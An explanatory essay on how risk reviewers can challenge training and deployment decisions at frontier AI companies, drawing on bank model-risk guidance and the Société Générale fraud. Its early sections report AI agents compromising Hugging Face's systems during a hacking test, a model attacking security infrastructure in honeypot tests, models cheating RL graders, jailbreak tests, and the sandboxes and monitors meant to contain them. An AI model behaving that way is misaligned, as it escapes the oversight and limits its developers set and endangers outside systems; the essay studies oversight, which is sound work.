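# Effective challenge in AI companies when risk reviewers lack frontier research expertise

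## What is second-line review, and why might it lack expertise in an AI company?

Effective challenge is a banking term for critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who can find its limitations and get changes made. US bank regulators asked for it in guidance issued in 2011. There is a similar need in frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers there know a new model from months of building it, so risk and compliance staff who question a decision about it are questioning people who understand it far better than they do.

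### The three lines

Companies in many industries divide risk management into three "lines". The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. In a 2020 IIA position paper, the first line delivers products and services and manages the risks that come with them. Second-line roles add "complementary expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and answers to the governing body, usually the board.

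Suppose an AI company is about to train a model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a scoring system rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. The research lead who designs the run and answers for its risks is in the first line. A risk manager in the second line asks the research lead to prove that the model cannot reach the internet during the run, and escalates the matter if no proof comes. Some months later, an internal auditor in the third line reviews both their records. If she found that the risk manager had approved several runs after they started, she would tell the board.

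On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced its 2020 paper on the Three Lines Model (IIA, *Statements of Position*). Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure intact, with second-line staff close enough to the first line to support it and separate enough to notice emerging risks. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, prefers the new wording to the old, which said that the second line "oversees" the first. But he thinks the new wording fits almost anybody, from the finance department to production supervisors, and notes that information security does the work of both the first and second lines.

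His objection matters in an AI company, where an engineer who builds the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) for a training run owns a control and may also warn researchers about the weaknesses of their plans. The 2020 paper allowed for this mix of roles. An organisation chart is therefore a poor guide to where the second line is, and it is easier to ask who questions a decision without owning it.

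### A training decision

A training decision is a choice to start, continue, change or stop training a model. OpenAI made several in the summer of 2026. Its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold at the time. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

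A reviewer of the restart would have had evidence about both model behaviour and containment to weigh. OpenAI first ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how models acted and gather evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend and responds to human oversight. For containment, the company now required stronger sandboxes for any workload that executes model-written code, and it added controls to cut risky workloads off from the internet. It also rebuilt its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors.

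The training run under review has not happened yet, so none of the behavioural evidence comes from it. The reviewer has to judge whether good behaviour at small scale predicts good behaviour at large scale, which is a research question. Someone who has trained models at several sizes will at least have seen that prediction hold or fail.

### A deployment decision

A deployment decision is a choice to put a model into use, inside the company or in public. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model of "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model of "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, in cybersecurity, and that it judged the safeguards good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would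 get its most advanced cyber functions.

The evidence for this decision was much richer because the model existed. It began with capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, the possibility that test material had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it produced working attack chains against both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

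The next evidence concerned safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built "honeypots" from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. Sol, without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra did not try in any. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool.

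The honeypots ran in a simulated environment, and OpenAI designed them around a failure it had already seen. A score of zero is good evidence about that failure and weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought of. A newcomer to the field could miss this and read these figures as showing that nothing is wrong. Distrusting the perfect ExploitBench score also took experience with benchmarks.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to setting in advance the test scores that may indicate a new level of risk, and to weighing them alongside expert attacks on the model and outside evaluations. It writes down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. The document is close to what other industries call a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured,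 defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

### Who would sit in the second line

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) was an early and detailed attempt to apply the three lines model to AI companies. Big technology companies and AI labs did not seem to use the model at the time, although three-quarters of the internal auditors in a large 2015 survey reported that their organisations did. The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works.

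In his scheme the first line runs from the research leads of individual projects up to the executive in charge of research or product. That puts OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, at the top of the first line. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quoted him from the press briefing on the August measures. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September did not name the people who approved the restart.

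The second line would consist mainly of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. Schuett advised big technology companies to expand the role of their existing risk teams, which mostly dealt with litigation and reputation, rather than create an AI-specific team, which could make it less clear who was responsible. Smaller labs usually had no risk team, so they could create one or assign its duties to other employees. Lawyers belong to the second line only while they advise, and move to the first line once they are responsible for ensuring compliance.

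He gave the second line two tasks. One is to supply expertise that the first line lacks. His examples include how to comply with the EU's AI Act, set a fairness threshold, test safety filters and, on the technical side, develop more truthful language models. The other is to monitor and challenge the first line's risk management. He called a practice ineffective if it misses its risk objectives and inadequate if fewer resources would have achieved the same result. He expected reviewers to track indicators such as the number of incidents or the percentage of staff with training.

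Any careful person can count incidents and training certificates, but it takes a researcher, and probably a good one, to teach other researchers how to make a language model more truthful.

A company's technical safety teams are the obvious candidates for second-line review, but Schuett noted that they, like ethics, policy and governance teams, rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He concluded that companies "should arguably avoid" giving them second-line duties. The later journal version of the article keeps that sentence unchanged, but adds the evaluation of dangerous model capabilities to the technical expertise a second line might supply. It also names OpenAI's new Preparedness team as an exception to the rule that smaller labs have no dedicated risk team. The journal version therefore gives the second line a larger technical role while still advising, tentatively,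 against the most likely source of technical staff. The Preparedness example suggests that a dedicated risk team with technical skills could be a solution, but Schuett did not say how such a team would acquire those skills, beyond a short remark on hiring.

### Where the gap comes from

Schuett cites a 2015 paper by Arndorfer and Minto, which found that second-line staff in other industries also often lack the skills to challenge the first line. Several features of frontier AI make this problem worse.

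Much of the relevant knowledge is unpublished, and people pick it up by doing the work. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour partly to "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning". Whoever tuned the grading knows which earlier versions the model learned to cheat and how it cheated. A risk officer may have access to every internal document and still not know what to look for. Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, also depends on hands-on experience. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because better tools and prompting may draw out more later. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or a weak test, and having run such tests helps a great deal in telling which.

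What reviewers learn goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by September it had one at the Critical level. In August it called for an approach that goes beyond its current Preparedness Framework, which a risk officer would have needed to learn that spring. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to this pace of change.

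The gap in expertise between reviewers and researchers is smaller where the science is unsettled, because the researchers do not know the answer either. A reviewer who assumes that they do will defer too readily.

The third difficulty is that the people close to the model produce most of the evidence about it. OpenAI ran the benchmarks on Astra, built the replacement when one benchmark looked unreliable, and designed the honeypots. It also brought in outside testers, and it does not identify the team behind each test, so staff whom Schuett would count as second line may have done some of this work. The general worry still holds, and one criticism Schuett collected is that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

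### What risk staff may know better

Researchers also lack some of the expertise that risk review requires, including legal expertise. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy laws including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A researcher can estimate what a model can do, but it takes a lawyer to determine whether an incident must be reported, to which authority and by what deadline.

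Risk specialists also bring methods. Nuclear power and aviation have long-established ways of identifying hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that the application of these methods to frontier AI remains comparatively limited, and that some emerging AI safety practices may even undermine established risk frameworks. One of their examples of a safety goal is that no single failure should cause loss of life. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed its network controls on the same principle, so that one compromised workload could not by itself open a route to the internet. A reviewer from aviation could have asked about that risk earlier without knowing how to train a language model. Staff from banks may remember reviews that failed there.

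Most AI-specific risk standards were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models existed, so a reviewer who follows one closely may miss the risks these models introduce.

### Understanding, independence and authority

Complaints about weak second lines tend to merge three questions: whether the reviewer understands the work, whether the reviewer is independent of the people who did it, and whether anyone has to listen to the reviewer. The 2011 bank guidance roughly separates these into competence, incentives and influence.

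Reviewers can differ in expertise, independence and authority. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders from several functions, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Its members probably understand the evidence better than a compliance department would. But their independence is limited because they are leaders of the company whose plans they review, and the IIA held in 2020 that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management" whatever their reporting lines. AI News reported that the group can recommend a delay, but that the company's leadership makes the final decision and should normally act on the advice. An outside law firm is more independent but knows little about training, and the company can ignore its opinion.

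Fixing one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, giving a risk officer a direct line to the board won't help her interpret a benchmark.

Authority can, however, make up for some missing understanding. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A reviewer who cannot follow what the model is doing therefore still has grounds to stop it. OpenAI applies similar logic when it classifies models, and has treated some as past a danger threshold because it could not rule out that they were. This approach also stops some harmless work. The final decision to release a model follows no such rule, so a reviewer who has only a doubt must persuade the people in charge.

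## What does the banking doctrine of effective challenge require?

Risk staff at banks also have to persuade people who know more than they do, and US regulators have set out what can help them succeed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 4 April 2011. Bankers mostly know it as SR 11-7, the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

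The regulators defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Banks use such models to approve loans, value securities and work out how much capital they need. Decisions based on a model can go wrong mainly because the model contains errors or because people use a sound model for something it does not suit, such as a new product or a changed market.

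Effective challenge was the regulators' guiding principle for managing this risk. Under their definition, reviewers must get changes made as well as find limitations, so an excellent critique that changes nothing is not effective challenge. In his speech *Op Risk Squared*, Levonian (2012), then an OCC official, described someone whose job is to poke at the model, see if it breaks, and stand up and say so if it does.

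### Incentives, competence and influence

The regulators made effective challenge depend on three conditions, and for each they named the things that produce it.

The first source of incentives is separation, meaning that the people who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for building or using it and no stake in the verdict. The regulators added that independence is "not an end in itself" but a way to give reviewers a reason to be honest, so the regulators wanted to judge it by what reviewers did as well as by reporting lines. Second, banks could tie reviewers' pay and performance ratings to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they were. The third source is a culture that encourages people to question decisions. Levonian told his audience not to underestimate it, because good controls struggle to overcome a bad culture.

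The guidance on model users shows why effective challenge requires the right incentives as well as knowledge. Users know a model's behaviour well and generally want one that works, but they tend to complain selectively. A trader whose results look better because a model overvalues his positions has little reason to report the error, and he may take the good results as a sign that the model is fine. Product teams in an AI company are probably in a similar position. They will hear quickly from customers if a model refuses harmless requests, but may never hear about a harmful request it should have refused.

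Competence means enough technical knowledge and modelling skill to analyse and criticise the model. Reviewers should also know the business and what it uses the model for. The regulators set no specific qualification, such as a degree or a number of years spent building models. They accepted that complex models may require a high level of technical expertise, but they never asked reviewers to match the developers. In an AI company, the equivalent standard would be the ability to independently analyse a training or deployment decision, which takes much more than following a presentation but doesn't require a research career.

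Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and support from senior management. Reviewers should have the authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and their manager should have enough rank to get problems fixed. Risk-control staff should be able to restrict a model's use. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until someone resolves them. The regulators treated past changes to models as one sign of reviewers' influence.

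Levonian said that when challenge is ineffective, one of the three conditions is generally missing. He called competence necessary but not sufficient, since a capable reviewer with good incentives gets no results if the bank ignores the findings.

The 2011 guidance does not use the term "three lines", but its roles fit them closely. Business units own the models and answer for them. Control staff manage validation. Internal audit evaluates the objectivity, competence and standing of the validators without repeating their work, so auditors also need sufficient expertise in modelling concepts. An AI company that copied this scheme would therefore need some technical knowledge in its third line, and would have to recruit for its second and third lines from the same small pool.

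### The three parts of validation

Most effective challenge in a bank happens through model validation, the independent checking that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. For example, a bank might validate a model that forecasts how many of its mortgage borrowers will default. The regulators divided validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

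To evaluate conceptual soundness, a validator examines how the developers designed and built the model. She reads their documentation, compares their approach with alternatives, and checks whether the borrowers in the historical data resemble the bank's current ones. She also does sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. If a small rise in assumed unemployment triples the forecast defaults, the model may be unstable. She also checks whether the developers' judgments are consistent with published research and sound industry practice.

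That last check is much harder to apply to frontier AI. A bank validator can look up decades of work on credit risk, whereas a risk officer in an AI company has little published work to consult, and industry practice may consist of what a few competitors do in private.

Ongoing monitoring begins when the mortgage model goes into use. In process verification, the validator confirms that the data feeds are still accurate, that only authorised people can alter the code and that the system logs every change. In benchmarking, she compares the forecasts with those of another model, perhaps from an outside vendor. The regulators warned against taking too much comfort from a close match with a benchmark. Both models could, for example, share a mistaken assumption about house prices. The validator also tracks overrides, which occur when loan officers reject the model's output and use their own judgment.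 Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently outperform the model, often mean that the model needs revision.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the validator makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The regulators' example was value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a bank sets its daily estimate at the 99% level, losses should exceed it on about 1% of days, or two or three times in 250 trading days. Ten such losses in that period would be a bad sign, as would three in one week, which could mean that the model fails when market conditions change.

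Back-testing is weakest for rare, severe losses. Levonian gave the example of copulas, formulas that describe how losses in different parts of a bank move together. Most of the common copulas look alike in the middle of the range, where nearly all the data are, and differ in the extremes, where there are almost none. A validator could back-test several and learn little about which to trust in a crisis. Levonian suggested comparing the results of several models instead.

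This problem is worse for the severe harms that most concern frontier AI companies, because some of them have never happened. A reviewer cannot back-test a forecast that a model will not help anyone cause mass casualties. She has to rely more on judging whether the tests and the reasoning behind them are sound, which is the part of validation that takes the most expertise.

When a bank lacks the data to validate a model properly before using it, the regulators said it should record the gap, tell senior management and other users, and add controls to compensate. They also asked banks to review every model at least once a year, and more often if warranted. A yearly cycle would be too slow for a company like OpenAI, whose models passed from the High to the Critical level in less than a year.

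### What developers may check themselves

The 2011 guidance acknowledges that the people who built a model are often best placed to test it. Developers and users may do some of the validation work if an independent party critically reviews it and does additional work. The regulators also warned that a developer is an important but not objective source of information, and that reviewers must not rely on the developer alone when assessing a model's quality.

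Levonian explained the reasoning in terms of the three conditions. Developers tend to have strong competence and, at least where models are concerned, strong influence, but in some cases their incentives are weaker. A bank that lets them validate their own models therefore needs a second source of challenge, though he pointed out that this need not be a separate validation group.

AI companies already rely heavily on developers' tests, so the banking rule would mainly change how they review the results. Suppose a research team reports that a new model did badly on a test of hacking ability. Before approving the report, a risk officer would have to judge whether the test was good and then get more evidence, for example by having a different team repeat the elicitation with better tools. If she couldn't run the second test herself, she would need to find people who could.

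The doctrine also relies heavily on documentation, which the regulators wanted to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its most important assumptions. They expected that developers who know a model well might not see the point of writing it all down, so they told banks to reward the work. Good documentation makes reviewers less dependent on conversations with developers. But developers can document only the limitations they know about, and reviewers are needed mainly to find the ones developers have missed.

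A bank may hire consultants to validate a model, but someone inside the bank must be able to understand and evaluate their results. An AI company would fall short of this standard if it commissioned an outside evaluation that nobody on its risk staff could interpret.

For models bought from vendors, who may keep their code secret, the regulators told banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. A bank can learn a lot about a model from how it responds to different inputs. AI evaluators work in much the same way, since even a model's own developers cannot fully work out its reasoning from its code or its internal numbers.

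### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new text with letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), published the same day, also rescinded the model risk management booklet in the OCC's handbook.

The new guidance keeps effective challenge but calls for "objective experts" to carry it out, where the 2011 guidance called for "objective, informed parties". These experts need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. They work throughout a model's life, from development to monitoring. An AI company could read this as support for reviewing training decisions, since a frontier model, unlike a mortgage model, can do damage before anyone decides to release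 it.

The agencies now treat incentives only as a matter of independence. The passages on challenge, validation and governance no longer mention reviewers' pay or corporate culture, and the agencies have dropped the warning about relying on the developer as the sole source. They mention incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest, when development and validation groups have different reporting lines. This is a loss, because independence removes a reviewer's reason to approve a bad model without giving her a reason to look hard for its faults.

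The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is rather than on how a bank organises its risk management. Regulators had already said in 2011 that independence should be judged by actions and outcomes, but they also generally expected validators to have had no part in building the model. The new text puts more weight on technical knowledge and modelling expertise.

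The argument for rigour over structure is attractive for an AI company because the few people who can review a training run properly may all work in research, and a strict rule on separation could exclude them. However, outsiders can check a reporting line but cannot easily check rigour, so a company that says its internal reviews are rigorous is asking them to trust it.

The agencies also relaxed the timing of validation. It should still generally come before a model's first use, but "an urgent business need" may now justify using the model first, with closer monitoring or limits on use until validation is done. The 2011 exception covered missing data and other limitations on the validation work itself. AI companies that compete to release models within weeks of each other would be unwise to adopt the new exception, because they could claim an urgent business need for almost every launch.

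The 2026 guidance also has three limits as a precedent. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although it may be relevant to a smaller bank with many or complex models. It is not binding, so a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", though the guidance still covers other kinds of AI model.

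The 2011 guidance was not formally a regulation either, but banks had reason to treat it as one. According to an opinion piece in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was legally a rule. The author thought that rigid use of the old guidance had slowed sensible uses of language models and welcomed the exclusion of generative AI, but objected that the agencies had not replaced the old guidance for these systems. The author expected examiners to keep asking banks what their effective challenge was for them.

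### Guidance for generative AI

In April the agencies announced plans to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. By June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, examiners were already asking banks about human oversight, outside vendors and "kill switches" in routine examinations under existing rules.

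The OCC went further on 4 November 2026, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for its examiners to use when they evaluate banks' AI. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence in general.) *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator and notes that it mostly lists things a bank "may" or "could" do. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the framework creates no new requirements.

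The OCC (2026) framework lists sixteen components, including "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge". The strength of a bank's controls could depend more on the consequences of a system's failure or misuse than on how sophisticated the system is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with greater consequences may warrant more independent validation.

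This approach helps a reviewer with little technical training, who can check an agent's permissions to see whether it can move money. It helps less in a company that builds frontier models, because the possible consequences there depend largely on what the model can do, and finding that out is a research task.

The framework also adapts older ideas about validation to systems that change. Morrison Foerster explain that model risk principles "may be instructive" for AI, but that a bank may adjust the frequency and independence of its checks to a system's consequences and rate of change. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, notes that validating a system once may not be enough when updates or new prompts can change its behaviour. Steptoe also stress that the people who oversee high-consequence systems need sufficient information,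 authority and practical ability to intervene. These requirements resemble two of the 2011 conditions, competence and influence. But the OCC wrote the framework for banks that use AI, so even on its strictest reading it does not cover an AI company's decision to train a model.

### Seen, raised and acted on

The three conditions matter together because a flaw has to pass through three steps before a decision changes. Someone must see it, raise it, and get the people in charge to act on it. Competence mainly affects the first step, incentives the second and influence the third. An illustrative model multiplies the chances:

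*chance that a flawed decision changes = chance the flaw is seen × chance it is raised once seen × chance it is acted on once raised*

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reviewer | Seen | Raised | Acted on | Decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak expert with independence and standing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Strong expert with neither | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Strong expert with independence only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
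| Strong expert with both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

On these figures, the weak expert changes three times as many flawed decisions as the strong expert who is afraid to speak and whom nobody listens to. The easiest way to improve a result is usually to raise the lowest number in its row. Doubling the weak expert's chance of seeing a flaw, from 0.3 to 0.6, doubles her result from 0.24 to 0.49. Perfect independence would raise it only to 0.27.

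Different invented numbers would change the ranking. If the weak expert sees one flaw in ten, the two reviewers do equally well. If she sees one in twenty, the strong expert does better, even without independence or standing. So the case for a non-specialist reviewer with authority depends on how many flaws in a training or deployment decision she can see, which is an empirical question.

The factors may also depend on each other. Managers are more likely to act on an objection from someone whose judgment they respect, so expertise can raise the third number as well as the first. If managers ignore a reviewer's objections, she may stop raising them. The flaws a weak expert sees are also likely to be the obvious ones, and if the researchers would have corrected some of those without her, her 0.24 overstates what she adds.

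The model leaves out false alarms, which could matter most for a reviewer who has a lot of authority and little expertise. If 10 of 100 decisions are flawed, the weak expert gets about 2.4 of them changed. If she also mistakes one in five of the 90 sound decisions for flawed ones, and raises and wins those arguments at the same rate, she would change between 14 and 15 sound decisions, or about six for every flawed one. Some of those changes would be harmless delays, and others would do damage. After a few months, the researchers would probably start to bypass her, her managers would stop backing her, and the 0.9 in the third column would fall.

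## How did second-line challenge fail at Société Générale and JPMorgan?

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on the bets of a single trader, Jérôme Kerviel. For more than a year, control staff had noticed anomalies in his trades, asked him about them and accepted his answers. The bank's internal inspectors reviewed emails and phone recordings to find out why and reported their findings in *Mission Green* (2008).

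### How Kerviel hid his bets

Kerviel's job was to trade turbo warrants, options that lapse if the price of a share or index crosses a set level. When the bank sold one to a client, it bought the underlying asset as a hedge, so that its gains and losses would roughly cancel out. From 2005 Kerviel also bet on which way prices would move, at first with fairly small sums. By the end of June 2007 he had a €28 billion bet that share indices would fall.

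To hide a bet, he recorded an invented trade in the opposite direction, so that the bank's systems showed a net position near zero. If he had bought index futures, which are contracts to buy at a set price on a later date, he entered a fake sale of the same size. He chose fake trades that nobody would need to confirm for some time, such as those with a start date weeks away, and cancelled them before anyone checked. The inspectors found 947 of these. Another 115 invented trades hid his profits and losses. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the company Solarworld at €63 and selling the same number at €53, a fictitious loss of €22.7 million.

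Kerviel ended 2007 with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he built up a €49 billion bet that share indices would rise, on a desk with a market risk limit of €125 million. The bank discovered the position on 20 January, closed it over the next three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the 2007 profit.

### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors counted as an alert any email exchange about Kerviel's trades that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly. They found 74, of which 39 had a direct link to the fraud, 25 had an indirect link and 10 had no link that they could establish. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a trade press article, gives 93. The higher number probably comes from earlier findings, because the article describes an investigation that had found no accomplice, while the May 2008 report raised the possibility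 of one.

| Control | Alerts | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | Breaches of limits and sudden jumps in stress-test results | Risk staff blamed recurring problems with recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figures returned to normal |
| Monthly comparison of trading and accounting results | 13 | Unexplained gaps, including one of €95 million | Staff asked for explanations and told managers, who did not react |
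| Comparison of trading and back-office records | 10 | Trades with no named counterparty (the other side of the trade) or broker | Staff did not check whether his answers were true |
| Review of accounting balances | 7 | Swings of up to €54 billion in a single account | Staff checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Comparison with a subsidiary's accounts | 5 | Earnings gaps of up to €1.1 billion | Accountants accepted that he had entered the wrong counterparty |
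| Exposure to counterparties | 2 | Very high exposure to one outside firm | Risk staff passed on the alert, and the team that received it did not try to understand his answer |
| Capital requirements | 1 | The same exposure, a week later | The questions led to the discovery |
| Other checks | 11 | Wrong dates, missing paperwork, high broker fees | Staff mostly corrected the item and moved on |

Each team saw a small part of the fraud. Kerviel also varied his techniques, so he less often had to explain himself to the same person twice.

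Some of the anomalies took almost no expertise to recognise. In May 2007 operations staff found a trade that was due to mature on a Saturday. In July a colleague queried a trade with a nominal value of €7 billion and a placeholder instead of the counterparty's name. Kerviel supported some of his answers with seven forged emails, and the bank's email archive had no record of any of them arriving. Four also contained anomalies, such as a signature that differed from the sender's usual one.

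Other warning signs took a trader's knowledge to recognize. Kerviel declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times his 2006 figure. Of this, €25 million supposedly came from exploiting mispriced warrants sold by competitors. The inspectors reconstructed that strategy trade by trade and found that it had earned him about €3 million. Someone who knew the warrant business might have been suspicious of the €25 million, but a back-office clerk would not have known how much the strategy could earn. His cash balances were also odd, with a surplus of €1.3 billion at the end of the year. But the inspectors conceded that these balances were hard to interpret, and other parts of the same business had balances just as large for legitimate reasons.

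Kerviel's first-line managers were well placed to apply this knowledge. But the direct manager who took over in April 2007 had no specific knowledge of trading and did not regularly check the two systems that would have exposed the fraud.

### The same eight trades, questioned twice

In January 2008 staff questioned Kerviel twice about the same eight forwards, which are like futures but agreed privately between two parties. He had just changed the recorded counterparty from a subsidiary of the bank to an outside broker. On 7 January a daily report showed a very high exposure to that broker. A member of the trading division's support team asked him to explain, and he replied that the trades reflected options business he had processed late. She later admitted she had not understood this. After a colleague pressed him to correct the entries, he cancelled them and the alert disappeared. On 10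 January the team told the risk department that he had corrected the trades, but did not explain what had been wrong.

Five days later, accounting staff found the eight trades while calculating how much capital the bank needed. The trades had been cancelled, but the calculation still included them because it used data from 8 January. Kerviel again gave an answer that the person asking did not understand, but this time that person told a manager. The next day a specialist in risk management standards phoned him several times and couldn't follow him either. On 17 January, after a meeting with him, staff asked for a signed contract or a document that the legal department had reviewed. On 18 January a member of the trading division went to see him, found his explanations unclear and insisted on better ones. By that evening the matter had reached a group of managers, one of whom suggested phoning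 the bank that Kerviel now named as his counterparty. The call showed that the trades were fictitious.

Nobody had gained expertise during those eleven days. The accountants probably persisted because they could not finish their own calculation without an answer, whereas the support team's problem ended when the alert cleared. A risk officer in an AI company who does not understand a researcher's explanation can likewise treat the question as still open.

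### Ignorance, deference or lack of authority?

Control staff at Société Générale noticed the anomalies and often raised them. They could not tell a false explanation from a true one because they lacked competence, the first of the three conditions considered here. But the inspectors mostly blamed other things. They found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow procedure. Otherwise, staff had done what their procedures required, which did not include checking that Kerviel was telling the truth or reporting a large anomaly to a superior. Incentives failed too. Back-office staff had to clear up discrepancies, and once a cancelled trade had cleared one up, their task gave them no reason to look further.

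They were also short of time. Trading volumes in the division had doubled in twelve months, and the middle office, which checks and supports traders' work, was understaffed throughout 2007 after many staff left.

Staff who did raise concerns had little influence. In April and May 2007 the middle office told two levels of Kerviel's management about anomalies he had explained incoherently, and neither manager reacted. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank with questions about his trading, including the purchase in two hours of 6,000 futures on the DAX, the German share index, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanations to his direct manager to verify, although they contradicted Eurex and did not fully answer its questions. The manager did not react.

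Even the formal separation of control staff from traders may have given little protection. Kerviel's trading assistant belonged to the operations division, which was independent of the traders, but he recorded almost 15% of the fictitious trades. Other departments often got their explanations of Kerviel's trades from the assistant. The inspectors suspected that he was an accomplice, but they could not question him during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts.

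A reviewer with trading experience would probably have caught the fraud earlier, perhaps in spring 2007, when accounting staff were already asking good questions about it. A persistent clerk with the right to contact any counterparty could also have caught it, for far less money. Neither would have achieved much if the managers who received their findings already knew. Kerviel always insisted that his superiors knew. The inspectors concluded that they did not, but Mediapart has described a later report that cast doubt on whether his direct superior could have been unaware after so many alerts. If that doubt is justified, the main failure was that reviewers lacked influence.

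The comparison with AI companies is limited because Kerviel was lying, and a phone call can expose a fake trade. In AI companies, a researcher's sincere but mistaken belief that a model is safe is probably more common than fraud, and a phone call cannot expose it.

### Four weaknesses of the three lines

The paper that Schuett cited for the claim that second-line staff often lack skills uses Kerviel as its main example. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, identified four weaknesses in the three lines model:

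1. The first line has poor incentives to control risk, because banks have mostly paid its staff for revenue.
2. The second line lacks independence. Risk managers may formally report to the board but deal with senior management from day to day, and over time they may adopt the views of the people they monitor.
3. The second line lacks skills and expertise. The authors' examples of work that demands them are validating complex models and valuing assets that rarely trade. Pay and seniority are higher in the first line, which makes it hard to attract qualified people to the second.
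4. Internal audit's assessment of risk may be inadequate or subjective, so that auditors examine the wrong things. At the Swiss bank UBS, auditors did find weaknesses at the desk that traded US mortgage derivatives, but took months to finish their report.

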